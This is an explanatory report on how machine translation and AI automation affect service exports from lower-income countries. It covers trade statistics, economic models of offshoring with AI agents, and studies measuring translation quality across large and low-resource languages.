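# Machine Translation and the Service Export Prospects of Lower-Income Countries

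## Service exports from lower-income countries and the place of language

A service export is a service that someone in one country sells to a customer in another. In many poor countries, tourism and shipping still bring in most of the revenue from service exports. Since the 1980s, a growing part of the trade has been office work done over telephone lines and the internet, such as answering customers' calls, keeping accounts, writing software and designing logos. Lower-income countries (here all low- and middle-income countries, including India and the Philippines) have won much of this work because wages there are lower than in the countries they sell to, and they do most of it in English.

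Machine translation, the automatic translation of text or speech, could let people in lower-income countries with poor English, or none, sell services to the same customers as those who speak it well. But the AI models that now do much of the translating can also answer calls, keep accounts and write software, so they could compete with the workers who sell these services.

### How a service crosses a border

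Trade law recognizes four ways of exporting a service (Wu, Bokor and colleagues, *Measuring servicification and impacts of services trade and policy*, 2026). The supplier can stay at home and send the service across the border, which is called cross-border supply and includes remote work. The customer can come to the supplier, as tourists do. The supplier can open a branch in the customer's country, or a worker can travel there temporarily. Branches accounted for 56 percent of world service exports in 2022, and cross-border supply for 35 percent (UNCTAD, *The Least Developed Countries Report 2025*, 2025).

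A graphic designer in Nairobi finds a shop owner in Ohio on a freelance platform, agrees on a price, sends a logo as a file and is paid through the platform, which takes a fee. An American airline pays a company in Manila to answer its customers' calls about lost luggage. This is business process outsourcing (BPO), the contracting out of routine office work, which also includes claims handling and data entry. A British bank hires a software firm in Bengaluru to maintain its payment system, on a contract that may run for years.

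Finally, a German carmaker opens its own engineering office in Pune. An office that a multinational owns and uses for its own technical or office work is called a global capability center. The carmaker has offshored the work, which means moving it abroad, but has not outsourced it, which would mean buying it from another firm. (The airline did both.) The Pune office bills its German parent, and because the two companies reside in different countries, statisticians record the payment as an Indian service export, as they do the British bank's payment.

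### The size of the trade

UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, compiles world trade figures with the World Trade Organization. UNCTAD's *International trade* (2026) puts world services exports at $9.7 trillion in 2025, up 8.3 percent from 2024 and almost double the level of a decade before. UNCTAD's *Digital services exports are growing fast* reports that services made up 27 percent of all exports in 2025, up from 23 percent in 2015.

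Developing economies accounted for about 30 percent of the world's service exports in 2024, according to UNCTAD's *Developing economies' trade in services*. UNCTAD's *Data Insights* puts their share of goods exports much higher, at 46 percent. Five economies (China, India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye) earned 56 percent of the group's service exports in 2024, and the others together held only 13 percent of the world market. UNCTAD found that the others had lost market share over the past decade. Singapore and the Emirates are also rich countries, so the share of lower-income countries must be somewhat below 30 percent.

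The least developed countries are about forty of the world's poorest economies, as listed by the United Nations. Their share of world services exports fell to 0.6 percent in 2025, the Indian magazine Down To Earth (2026) reported, citing UNCTAD's September 2026 trade update. Their exports grew by 3 percent a year over the decade, while the world's grew by 6.7 percent.

That fall dates from the pandemic and should not be attributed to AI. By UNCTAD's figures, the share rose from 0.44 percent in 2005 to 0.77 percent in 2019, then dropped to 0.61 percent in 2020. These countries depend on travel and transport, and their travel earnings fell by 64 percent in 2020. Generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or speech on request) came into general use only after the chatbot ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The 2025 share was not a new low, since UNCTAD's preliminary estimate for 2024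 was 0.5 percent.

Digitally deliverable services are those that a supplier can provide remotely over computer networks. According to UNCTAD, they make up 56 percent of services exports worldwide and about 61 percent in developed economies, but only 16 percent in the least developed countries. Applied to total services exports, these shares imply that the least developed countries export roughly $9 billion of such services a year, less than 0.2 percent of the world total.

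Digitally deliverable services extend far beyond call centers and coding to include insurance, banking, patent royalties and engineering advice. UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology* (2026) notes that not all of this trade goes over a network; a consultant who flies to the client still counts, for example. Developing economies exported an estimated $1.3 trillion of these services in 2025, compared with almost $4.2 trillion from developed economies. Developing economies' exports grew slightly faster, by 10 percent against 9 percent, but the gap between the few successful exporters and the others widened.

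### Why governments turned to services

For decades, the standard advice to poor countries was to build factories. According to Wu and colleagues, this was because manufacturing could employ large numbers of unskilled workers, grew more efficient with scale, bought from and sold to the rest of the economy, and made goods that could be exported. Services seemed to offer few of these advantages. Before the World Trade Organization's services agreement of the 1990s, economists commonly considered most services impossible to trade.

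Much of that argument no longer holds now that telecommunications are cheap. Many services have since matched or beaten manufacturing in productivity growth, and they tend to employ more women. A software office also doesn't need a port, which matters to a landlocked country. Service exports therefore appeal to governments of countries with many young graduates and few factories. In UNCTAD's *Services trade surges, but developing countries risk falling behind* (2026), the agency's deputy head, Pedro Manuel Moreno, says young people from Cameroon to Bangladesh to Rwanda could "connect their skills to global demand". The United Nations' development goals include doubling the least developed countries' share of world exports by 2030.

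Governments' hopes for service exports involve some wishful thinking. A service sector can grow without exporting more, and most service jobs in the least developed countries are informal and unproductive, as UNCTAD (2026) warned in a press release. Street traders count as service workers, but the jobs that governments have in mind go to people with schooling, a reliable internet connection and, usually, good English.

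### English and the early entrants

A freelancer has to understand the listing, write a proposal and ask about the brief, and may have to dispute an invoice. On the large international platforms, most of this happens in English. A call center agent has to speak it in real time, sometimes with an annoyed customer. Programmers need less conversation, but they still work from English specifications and manuals. The language cost is the extra time, error and lost business that arise when buyer and seller do not share a language. It can be high enough to prevent a sale, in which case the statistics do not record it.

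English matters most because the United States is the largest buyer of this work and many firms in continental Europe also buy in English. Where buyer and seller share another language, trade follows that language instead. Call centers in Morocco, Tunisia and Madagascar serve France, and offices in the Chinese city of Dalian serve Japan. Economists usually estimate the effect of a common language with a gravity model, a statistical model that explains trade between two countries by their size, the distance between them and links such as a shared language. Wu and colleagues note that the basic pattern holds for services as well as goods, and that distance still reduces services trade even though a file costs nothing to send.

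India and the Philippines acquired English through colonial rule. In India it remained the language of the universities, the higher courts and much of the civil service after independence in 1947, so the country's engineers trained in English. Texas Instruments, an American chip maker, opened a design office in Bangalore in 1985 and sent its work back to the United States by satellite. In the early 1990s the Indian government set up software parks with satellite links and tax breaks, and at the end of that decade Western companies needed many programmers to fix old code before the year 2000. The Philippines was under American rule for most of the first half of the twentieth century, and its schools taught in English. Filipino agents knew American speech and brands, so the country was well suited to voice work when call centers began moving abroad around 2000. India's software industry and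 the Philippines' call center industry now each employ more than a million people.

English alone, however, has not been enough to make countries strong service exporters. Uganda, Malawi and Zambia use it in government and secondary schools, and all three are still classed as least developed countries. According to Down To Earth, UNCTAD attributes the weak performance of such countries to poor connectivity, inadequate regulation, missing skills and the cost of receiving payments. Half of the countries where remittances cost the most are least developed countries. According to UNCTAD, Africa and Latin America together supply only 2.5 percent of the world's exports of telecommunication and computer services. Even perfect machine translation would remove only the language barrier. Its value must depend on whether the other barriers have already fallen, so a Brazilian or Vietnamese programmer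 is more likely to benefit than a Malawian one.

### Machine translation

The first machine translation systems, from the 1950s on, applied dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, and the results were poor. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM tried statistics instead. They took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, counted how often words in one version matched words in the other, and had a computer choose the most probable translation. Google opened a free service on this principle in 2006. Such systems assembled sentences from fragments, and the results were often disjointed. Neural translation, which Google began to adopt in 2016, replaced the counts with a network that turns the whole sentence into numbers and then produces the translation word by word, and its output was far more fluent. Both methods depended on large collections of translated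 text, which do not exist for low-resource languages, those with little digital text or speech on which to train AI systems. Developers train large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to continue text of every kind, and translation is one of many things the models learn in the process. A user can ask for a formal tone, supply a list of technical terms, or skip translation and request a polite English reply to a customer's complaint, though quality still varies a great deal by language.

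### Two opposed effects

A bookkeeper in Dakar who works in French can use a language model to write a convincing proposal in English, win a client in Texas and discuss his accounts with him by email. The model lowers the language barrier, and Senegal gains a service export that it did not have before. But the client can buy the same model. If it can sort his invoices and draft his tax return itself, he may not need a bookkeeper in Dakar or anywhere else.

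The net effect will differ from job to job, depending on how much of an obstacle language was, how much of the job the software can do, and whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper. Exporting countries also compete with one another. If English skills stop being scarce, countries that already have them lose part of their advantage. A bookkeeper in Dakar may then take a client from one in Manila, which would leave lower-income countries as a group no better off.

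Down To Earth reports that UNCTAD, in its September 2026 update, said AI could cut the cost of producing and delivering digital services. UNCTAD also warned that automating routine tasks could close off the activities through which developing countries have usually entered the market, though it did not measure this effect. The totals show no slump so far. According to UNCTAD, services other than travel and transport grew by just over 10 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But that total includes bank fees and patent royalties as well as call centers, so it could hide a large loss in call centers. Wu and colleagues think it is too early to link AI to trade outcomes at all. Data on single platforms, firms and occupations offer a better chance of separating the effects of lower costs from those of automation.

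### How researchers isolate the effect of AI

Most studies of such data use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose a freelance platform carried these monthly numbers of job posts before and after the release of ChatGPT:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing jobs | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
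| Jobs ChatGPT cannot do | 1,000 | 1,050 | +50 |

Writing lost 100 posts, while the other jobs gained 50. If writing had grown as they did, it would have reached 1,050 posts, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is −100 minus 50, or −150 posts.

This estimate assumes that, without ChatGPT, writing jobs would have changed by as much as the comparison jobs did. Nobody can observe that outcome, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in earlier months. ChatGPT must also have no effect on the comparison group. If clients spend what they save on writing on the other jobs, part of the +50 is itself an effect of ChatGPT, and −150 overstates the damage to writing. Because the subtraction also removes anything that affects both groups equally, a study of this kind can show that writing lost ground to other work without showing whether the platform's workers as a whole earned more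 or less.

A placebo test repeats the analysis with a false date or group, for which a sound method should find no effect. Here a researcher might pretend that ChatGPT came out in November 2021 and use only data from before the real release. If the calculation again gives a large loss, writing jobs were already declining, and the first result is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the loss.

Researchers often decide which jobs belong in the affected group by using exposure, a score for how much of a job or skill AI could do. They typically break an occupation into tasks and ask people or a language model to judge which ones AI could perform or greatly speed up. Translators score high and electricians low. The score measures what AI could do, not what has happened, so a translator whose clients have all left can have the same exposure as a programmer who now takes on twice as many contracts.

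## Economic models of cheaper translation and automated service work

Economists model trade in services by assuming that clients hire the cheapest supplier for each task. Machine translation and AI change suppliers' costs, and the models differ mostly in which costs fall and what happens to the people who lose work.

### Three suppliers for one task

A furniture shop in Texas needs someone to enter and check its invoices every month, which takes two hours. (All the numbers here are invented.) A local bookkeeper charges $30 an hour, or $60. A bookkeeper in Dakar charges $7.50 an hour, or $15, but hiring her costs the shop another $50. Of this, $35 is the language cost of misread instructions and repeated messages, and $15 is the coordination cost of explaining the job, waiting out the time difference and paying the platform's fee. AI software costs $10 to run, but someone in the shop has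 to spend more than two hours, worth $70, finding and fixing its mistakes. The totals are $60 for the local bookkeeper, $65 for the one in Dakar and $80 for the software, so the shop hires the local bookkeeper.

Machine translation then cuts the language cost from $35 to $10. The bookkeeper in Dakar now costs $40 in all, and the work moves to Senegal. Next the AI improves until it costs $5 to run, plus $20 for someone in Texas to spend 40 minutes checking its output. At $25 in all, the software is the cheapest option, and Senegal loses the export.

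But the bookkeeper in Dakar can use the same software. Her 40 minutes of checking cost $5, and the software costs another $5. If she also uses it to write her messages and understand the shop's files, the cost of language and coordination might fall to $10. Her total is then $20, and she gets the job back.

| | Local bookkeeper | Bookkeeper in Dakar | AI, checked in Texas | AI, checked in Dakar |
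|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | **$60** | $15 + $50 = $65 | $10 + $70 = $80 | – |
| Translation improves | $60 | **$15 + $25 = $40** | $80 | – |
| AI improves | $60 | $40 | **$5 + $20 = $25** | – |
| Bookkeeper in Dakar adopts AI | $60 | $40 | $25 | **$5 + $5 + $10 = $20** |

Suppose a bookkeeper in Manila who already serves foreign clients now earns $5 on each job instead of $15. Her hourly pay is the same, but she needs three jobs to fill the hours that one used to fill. The client's cost falls from $40 to $20, but even if clients order twice as much bookkeeping in response, her hours are still down by a third. The technology can therefore help newcomers and hurt established exporters, since someone who never had a foreign client before gains $5 a job while she loses $10.

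A client prefers the foreign worker to a local one with the same tools when

*h* × (*w* − *w\**) > *c*

where *h* is the hours of human work left in the task, *w* and *w\** are the home and foreign wages, and *c* is the cost of language and coordination. With two hours of work, the wage gap is worth $45. With 40 minutes it is worth $15, and with ten minutes only $3.75. As AI takes over more of a task, low wages count for less, and the foreign worker keeps the job only if *c* falls about as fast as *h*.

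*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) points out that software engineers abroad often lack the informal knowledge that colleagues at headquarters pick up, and that a coding assistant could supply part of it. Because the wage gap is so large, this could make offshore engineers more attractive to employers. The argument is theoretical, but many firms could easily act on it, since about 58 percent of those in the study's sample already employed at least one technical worker in India in 2021–2022.

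### Trade in tasks

The standard model of such choices comes from Gene Grossman and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, in *Trading Tasks* (2008). Older trade theory had countries exchanging finished goods. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg instead let a firm split its production into many small tasks and do each one wherever it is cheapest. They line the tasks up by how hard they are to do at a distance. To replace one hour of home labor on task *i*, the firm needs β*t*(*i*) hours of foreign labor, where *t*(*i*) is the difficulty of that particular task and β is a general cost of offshoring that applies to all of them. The firm sends tasks abroad until it reaches a task *I* for which the two locations cost the same:

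*w* = β*t*(*I*)*w\**

In the bookkeeping example, the home wage is four times the foreign wage, so a firm would offshore any task for which β*t*(*i*) is below 4. If β falls from 2 to 1.6, the cutoff for *t* rises from 2 to 2.5, and the firm offshores more tasks.

The paper is famous for showing that a fall in β can raise wages in the rich country, even for the kind of worker whose tasks went abroad. The firm saves money on every task it had already offshored, as well as on the new ones. This saving acts much like a rise in the productivity of the workers who stayed, so the firm can expand and hire. But lower prices for goods that use a lot of such labor, and the need for displaced workers to find other jobs, may outweigh this gain.

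Machine translation fits the model fairly well, but as a change in *t* rather than a fall in β. Language matters far more for handling complaints than for maintaining a database, so better translation would lower *t* mostly for tasks that involve a lot of talking and writing, and would change the order of tasks along the line.

AI fits less well because the original model has no machine that can do a task by itself. Once economists add one, each task goes to the cheapest of three suppliers, as in the example. Tasks are easiest to send abroad when a firm can describe them in writing, receive the finished work as a file and check it on arrival. Such tasks are also convenient to give to AI, so automation may start with work that has already moved abroad. But the productivity effect applies to AI too. A software company that saves money on testing may start more projects and order more of the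 work it still buys from Bengaluru.

The trade economist Richard Baldwin put the two forces together in *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019), whose title joins globalization and robotics. In Baldwin's account, transport first made it cheap to move goods, communications then made it cheap to move ideas, and digital technology now lets people sell their labor in a country without traveling there. Baldwin calls this telemigration, and machine translation is one of the tools that make it practical. At the same time, software takes over some of the tasks in office jobs. Baldwin and Rikard Forslid (2020) were hopeful about lower-income countries, concluding that as factories need fewer workers and services become easier to trade, development may look more like India's than like China's.

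That conclusion depends on trade growing faster than automation. Much of the office software that Baldwin described in 2019 moved data between systems and answered simple queries. Language models can also write, program and design, which are services that foreign freelancers sell. Baldwin was right that trade and automation would grow at the same time, but his argument gives exporters no way to predict which will have the larger effect on a given job.

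### Workers, solvers and AI agents in two regions

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School in Spain, have built a model with such a mechanism. They assume that firms organize knowledge work as a hierarchy. In a call center, for example, most people take calls and pass billing disputes they can't resolve to a supervisor. They call the people who take calls workers and the supervisors solvers. Each person has a certain amount of knowledge and a fixed amount of time. Problems vary in difficulty, and a job gets done only if somebody on it knows enough. Helping takes up the solver's time, so firms benefit from keeping the most knowledgeable people away from routine calls.

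*Offshoring in a Knowledge Economy* (Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) had already applied this setup to trade. When people in a rich North and a poor South can form teams across the border, all southern workers but only the best northern workers get better matches. Inequality rises among southerners who are not managers.

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, add AI to a model of a world with two regions. Before AI, the rich region specializes in solving problems and sells that service to the emerging region, which specializes in routine work. AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same level of knowledge, and each can replace a person with that level. The agents are autonomous, so they can take on jobs themselves as well as advise people. All the computing power is in the rich region.

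The results depend on the agents' level of knowledge. Basic AI has about as much knowledge as a worker had before AI, and advanced AI (which the paper calls "sophisticated") has about as much as a solver. The table shows a simplified version of the model with invented numbers, in which each region has 300 people and one solver can help five workers. It leaves out wages, which lead people to change roles in the full model.

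| | Before AI | Basic AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich region, human solvers | 80 | 100 | 45 |
| Rich region, human workers | 220 | 200 | 255 |
| Rich region, AI agents | none | 360 workers | 60 solvers |
| Emerging region, solvers | 20 | 60 | 5 |
| Emerging region, workers | 280 | 240 | 295 |
| Rich region's net exports of solvers' help | 36 | −12 | 54 |

Before AI, the rich region's 220 workers need 44 solvers. It has 80, and the other 36 help workers in the emerging region.

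Basic AI adds 360 workers in the rich region, and these AI agents get stuck on hard problems just as human workers do. The region now has 560 workers, who need 112 solvers. That raises the price of a solver's time, which leads the best human workers in both regions to become solvers. The rich region still has only 100 solvers, so it must buy the help of 12 more from abroad. A former call center agent in Manila might now handle the cases that AI agents in a Virginia data center could not. The emerging region used to import problem solving and now exports it. With a smaller amount of basic AI, the rich region would still export help, but less than before.

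With advanced AI, the new agents are solvers. Help becomes cheap, and people who were only just good enough to be solvers go back to routine work. The rich region now has 105 solvers, human and artificial, for 255 workers who need only 51. It sells the rest of the help to the emerging region, where nearly everyone now does routine work. The old pattern has become stronger. In a 2025 conference talk, Ide and Talamàs gave the short version: less offshoring if AI is basic, more if it is sophisticated. (The table simplifies here, because in their model of a single economy firms also use advanced agents for routine work.)

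Both the reversal and the reinforcement can create winners and losers within the emerging region. In the single-economy model from *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), basic autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable people in two ways: it competes with them for routine work, and the best problem solvers stop supervising them and supervise AI agents instead. The most knowledgeable people gain. Advanced AI benefits both the least and the most knowledgeable, since the least knowledgeable get cheap help with hard problems. Applied to the Philippines, this would mean that basic AI helps experienced supervisors and hurts new recruits, even as the country moves into better-paid exports.

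In the model, better AI leads to more offshoring of routine work because people can always find something else to produce. AI changes their roles and pay but does not leave them idle. The furniture shop, by contrast, has a fixed number of invoices. Some service work is open-ended (most companies could use more software), but an airline has a limited number of lost-luggage claims to handle. The model is therefore a better guide to programming than to call centers.

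### Where the computing power is

The paper's two results also depend on where the agents run, and both would reverse if the agents ran in the emerging region. If the 360 basic agents ran in a data center there and every person kept the job shown in the table, the region would have 600 workers, who need 120 solvers, but only 60 solvers. It would import the help of the other 60, more than the 36 it imported before AI, so basic AI would reinforce the old pattern. If the 60 advanced agents ran there instead, the region would have 65 solvers for 295 workers, who need only 59, and would export the help of the other six.

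This result is calculated from the invented numbers, and Ide and Talamàs do not report such a case. But it suggests their findings mean that, as long as help crosses borders freely, the location of the computers need not change anyone's job, only which country's exports include the agents' work and, more importantly, who collects the income from the computers.

The assumption of concentration is roughly accurate for now. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*, a summary from the authors' business school, notes that data centers cluster in rich countries, especially the United States. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes a "Compute North" that controls the advanced chips and a "Compute South" that has to rent them. A firm in Manila that rents can use AI agents but doesn't receive the income that goes to their owners.

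The effects of regulation also depend on where it applies. If all countries limited AI to giving advice, lower-skilled workers would get a larger share of the benefits, but total output would be lower. A ban on autonomous AI in the emerging region alone does little to help those workers and harms the region's most knowledgeable people. A ban in Manila, for example, would not stop a bank in New York from replacing its Filipino contractors with AI agents. Ide and Talamàs conclude that only the countries that host the computing power can meaningfully regulate autonomy.

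### The model and today's agents

Ide and Talamàs's assumption that AI can work autonomously was bold when they began this work, but agents now carry out whole projects, particularly in software. Agents still need checking, and the blogger danbjork, in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, describes current tools as requiring substantial human guidance. The degree of autonomy matters because AI that can only advise has the opposite effect on inequality from autonomous AI. In the single-economy model, advisory AI helps the least knowledgeable people most because it does not compete for routine work. New call center recruits should therefore do well where software suggests answers to them, and badly where similar software takes the calls itself.

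The assumption that knowledge runs along a single scale is weaker. In the model, an agent that can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one, but a real agent might draft a sound contract and then misread a scanned receipt. *The Turing Valley* (2024), a working paper from the same research program, drops the single scale, so people and machines can no longer be ranked. Value comes partly from having one attempt each problem and pass the ones it can't solve to the other. If knowledge doesn't run along a single scale, the same AI can be basic for one part of an exporter's work and advanced for another, and there is no single prediction for services as a whole.

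The model also holds the agents' knowledge fixed, while in practice it rises every few months. If AI passes quickly from basic to advanced, workers in an emerging economy could move up into supervision and then be pushed back down. Training a good supervisor takes years, so if a government planned for the first stage, its supervisors might not be ready until the second.

The model could account for language through the time a solver spends on each problem. Explaining a fix takes longer when the solver and worker share no language, so better translation would let each solver help more workers abroad. This should increase trade whichever region sells the help.

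These results are theoretical. The replication code for the article (2025) reproduces its figures from simulations and uses no outside data. The model is useful because it shows that AI replacing offshored workers is only one of several possible outcomes, and it specifies the conditions for the others.

### Unequal translation

Most of these models assume that communication becomes cheaper for every country. Steven Weber, a political scientist at Berkeley, disputes this in *The 2020s political economy of machine translation* (2020), where he compares translation to the American railroads of the 19th century. Sending freight was very cheap between hubs such as Chicago and St. Louis, more expensive from a hub to a small town, and very expensive between two small towns. The railroads brought the hubs so much closer together that small towns became relatively more remote, and business moved from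 the towns to the cities.

English, Chinese, Japanese and the large Western European languages also act as hubs. Weber expected translation to improve everywhere, but most between these hubs. Speakers of low-resource languages, many of them in poorer countries, could lose business even as their own translation tools improved. Suppose a client's language cost falls from $35 to $25 with an Ethiopian designer who writes in Amharic, and from $40 to $5 with a Brazilian designer. The language cost of hiring the Ethiopian designer was $5 lower and is now $20 higher. Weber compares this to trade diversion, in which two countries cut tariffs for each other and a third loses customers.

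Companies that gather customers in one place, such as search engines and social networks, gain power when language stops dividing their markets, and some of them, including Google, also lead in translation. A freelancer who can now reach clients worldwide may have to do so through one of a few of these companies. People who rely on machine translation may also think they understand each other better than they do. A client and a designer can both be sure they have agreed on a brief, then find out on delivery that they had not. Weber thinks such errors could erode trust for a decade or more.

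An essay on Convoco's site makes the optimistic reply that language barriers cost about as much as formal trade restrictions, and that better translation would let small firms and professionals in places like Nairobi or Dhaka bid for projects abroad. (Dhaka is the better example, because English is an official language in Kenya.) Weber agrees that translation increases trade and, drawing on gravity estimates, expects a large gain where it works well. The essay's argument doesn't by itself answer Weber, because the dispute is over who gets that gain.

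A better answer is that someone who sells services to the United States needs translation only between their own language and English, the biggest hub on Weber's map. Weber reports that even in 2020, Google Translate worked moderately well between English and less common languages, but poorly between two uncommon ones. The worst part of the railroad analogy therefore rarely applies to service exports. Brazilian sellers may still pull ahead of Ethiopian ones, as the diversion argument suggests, but that depends on how well translation works for each language pair, which has changed a great deal since 2020.

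Weber proposes subsidizing work on small languages with a tiny surcharge on the transactions that translation makes possible between big ones, much as 20th-century telephone schemes paid for rural lines. Weber and Mehandru (2022) keep the comparison with railroads and container shipping in the version published in the journal *Business and Politics*.

### The lost labor-cost advantage

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), worry that labor-saving technology could make poor countries poorer. These countries have mostly grown by exporting labor-intensive goods and services, because their labor is abundant and cheap. If technology reduces the need for labor everywhere, the world will pay less for these exports. A country that relies on them can then afford fewer imports, and may become poorer even if its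 workers are as productive as ever. Meanwhile, the income from the new technology tends to go to a few very large firms, most of them in rich countries, where lower-income countries cannot tax it.

The bookkeeping example illustrates this argument, because low wages in Dakar hardly matter once only ten minutes of human work remain in the task.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) applies the same logic to service exports. South Korea began with simple manufactures and used what it learned to move on to harder ones. Several African governments hope to follow a similar path with digital services; Kenya, for example, wants a million outsourcing jobs within five years. If AI can do remote work for less than any human, the entry-level jobs disappear, along with the skills and contacts that workers would have gained in them and taken into new firms. The loss of skills and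 contacts would not show up in trade figures until much later.

One reply to Korinek and Stiglitz is that poor countries also buy services. danbjork points out that low-income countries have few accountants, lawyers and engineers for AI to displace, and that getting such services at all may be the more urgent problem. A clinic that could never afford a bookkeeper might welcome one that costs $5. *AI meets trade* (2026), which simulates many countries and industries, also finds that countries slow to adopt AI can gain from cheaper imports made with it, but that they need strong adoption at home to stay competitive in the industries most exposed to AI. The reply is a good argument about living standards, but it doesn't rebut most of what Korinek and Stiglitz say about service exports.

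For exports, the more promising answer is that exporters can use AI themselves. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) examines when that helps a country that has to import its AI. The bookkeeper in Dakar who uses AI produces more per hour, but $5 of the $10 billed to the shop goes abroad to a software vendor.

In Levy Yeyati's model, both exporters and local service firms use foreign agents, and the effect on national income depends heavily on which of them does. Suppose people spend 40 percent of their income on tradable goods and 40 percent on local services that agents can help produce. (These shares are also invented.) If local firms start paying a tenth of their revenue to foreign vendors and exporters' output stays the same, national income falls by 9 percent in the model. If exporters pay out a tenth instead, income recovers once their output has grown by 11 percent. Exporters with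 lower costs can bring in that money by finding new customers abroad, while a local accounting firm is still limited to customers in its town.

The result also depends on how much of the saving the vendor keeps. If a task costs $10 by hand and $2 to run on an agent, a vendor that keeps a quarter of the $8 saving charges $4. Using Brazil's national accounts from before generative AI, Levy Yeyati calculates that if vendors keep more than about 15 percent of the saving, further use of agents in local services reduces value added at constant prices, however cheap the agents are to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66 percent. Both thresholds apply once wages have fallen to the lowest level people will accept for paid work, so that further displacement reduces paid hours. Nobody has measured the vendors' actual share, so Levy Yeyati tries a range of values.

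The export side of the model takes the world price as given, and Korinek and Stiglitz's argument applies here. One exporter who adopts AI can win customers at the going price. If bookkeepers in Dakar, Manila and Lahore all adopt it, competition will drive the price down, and each country will need to sell more to earn the same income. Levy Yeyati finds that when the export price is lower, a country's output must grow more to protect both its income and its consumption. Lower-income countries can therefore gain from AI in their export industries, but those that adopt it before their competitors gain the most.

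## How well machines translate the languages and conversations of service work

In the invented bookkeeping example, better translation cut the language cost of hiring someone in Dakar from $35 to $10. The real saving depends on how often translations go wrong, how serious the mistakes are and who has to fix them. Researchers have measured the first two for many languages, but they know much less about what the mistakes cost people at work.

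### Scoring a translation

The most trusted way to judge a translation is to ask people who know both languages. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes the two standard procedures. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each mistake and label its type and severity, and a formula turns the labels into a score. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark each mistake and label only its severity, then rate the whole passage from 0 to 100.

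Even careful annotators disagree a lot about translation quality. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rounds of human annotation reached only 0.47 on which passages had no errors. AI models agreed with people less, with scores between 0.05 and 0.37.

Automatic scores are much cheaper. Older ones, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or letter sequences that a machine's version shares with a human translation, so they penalize a good translation that uses different words. Newer ones, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on human ratings. Many researchers now use a large language model as the judge instead. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Cohere, compares such scores with human labels on 24,000 passages in ten languages. The task was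 to decide which of two translations was better, or whether they tied. The best language model matched the human label 51 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a COMET-type score and 44 percent for a BLEU-type score.

These scores can also miss errors that any client would notice. *In the Blind* (2026) used three of them to choose the best translation from 26 combinations of model and prompt. For one piece of film dialogue meant to be translated into Kazakh, the candidate that scored best on all three was in fluent Russian. When people later rated the chosen translations, their ratings of text-only documents had a correlation of only 0.07 with MetricX. This is a hard test because all the candidates had already scored well, but a buyer comparing good products faces the same problem.

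Clients also want translations that use their own product names, keep a polite tone or leave a web page working, and a general quality score may miss these things. When Cohere's team gave several systems a glossary, Google Translate used the required terms 38 percent of the time and DeepL 48 percent, while several large language models reached about 90 percent. Cohere sells a competing model, but the test came from a public contest. None of these measures shows whether the client came back with more work.

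### Large languages

Researchers compare translation systems every year at the Conference on Machine Translation. Under the rules for the 2026 conference (WMT26), human annotators rate nearly all the entries, and systems lose marks for ignoring instructions about formality or terminology. *In the Blind*, which analyzes the ratings, reports that six of the strongest systems, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged about 83 out of 100 from English into Indonesian.

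The Indonesian scores don't show that Indonesian is easier to translate than German, where the same systems averaged about 69, because annotators rated a different mix of documents. Across all languages, people who translated from scratch still came first. Six systems beat people who corrected machine output when all passages were weighted equally, but none did when all documents were weighted equally.

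Error rates are easier to relate to work. Kocmi and colleagues had people mark one strong system's translations of the contest's 2024 and 2026 texts. The table gives the share of passages with at least one major error.

| From English into | 2024 texts | 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6% | 17.5% |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| Arabic | 19.7% | 34.9% |

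The error rate was higher in 2026 because the organizers chose harder texts and some of the annotators were different, not because the system got worse. If a Brazilian designer receives a brief of ten such passages, and errors occur independently in each, the chance of at least one major error is about 50 percent at the 2024 rate and 85 percent at the 2026 rate. An ordinary brief is probably closer to the 2024 texts. *In the Blind* counts 0.3 major errors per passage even in translations that people wrote from scratch.

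A designer also has to answer the client in English, but WMT26 did not test translation into English. The evidence for that direction comes mostly from automatic scores. Han, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested models from the Chinese company Xiaomi. On one set of 28 languages, Xiaomi's largest model scored 94.6 out of 100 in both directions. Direction seems to matter little for languages with plenty of training text.

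Han and colleagues also tested 46 languages, which include Hindi, Indonesian and Khmer according to *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026). In translation from English, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 94.2 on a COMET-type score, GPT-5 93.1 and Google Translate 91.4, but Google Translate ranked first on a BLEU-type score. In averages like these, a good result for Hindi can offset a poor one for Khmer. The test sentences are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

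### Low-resource languages

*AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026) reports results by language and direction. Professional translators put summaries of 230 scientific papers into six African languages, and the researchers tested AI models on the same sentences. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores on a version of COMET for African languages, which are not comparable with the scores above. In half of the tests, the model also received ten sample translations.

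| | Out of English, no samples | Out of English, ten samples | Into English, no samples | Into English, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 58.4 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 69.1 |
| Amharic | 61.7 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 69.7 |
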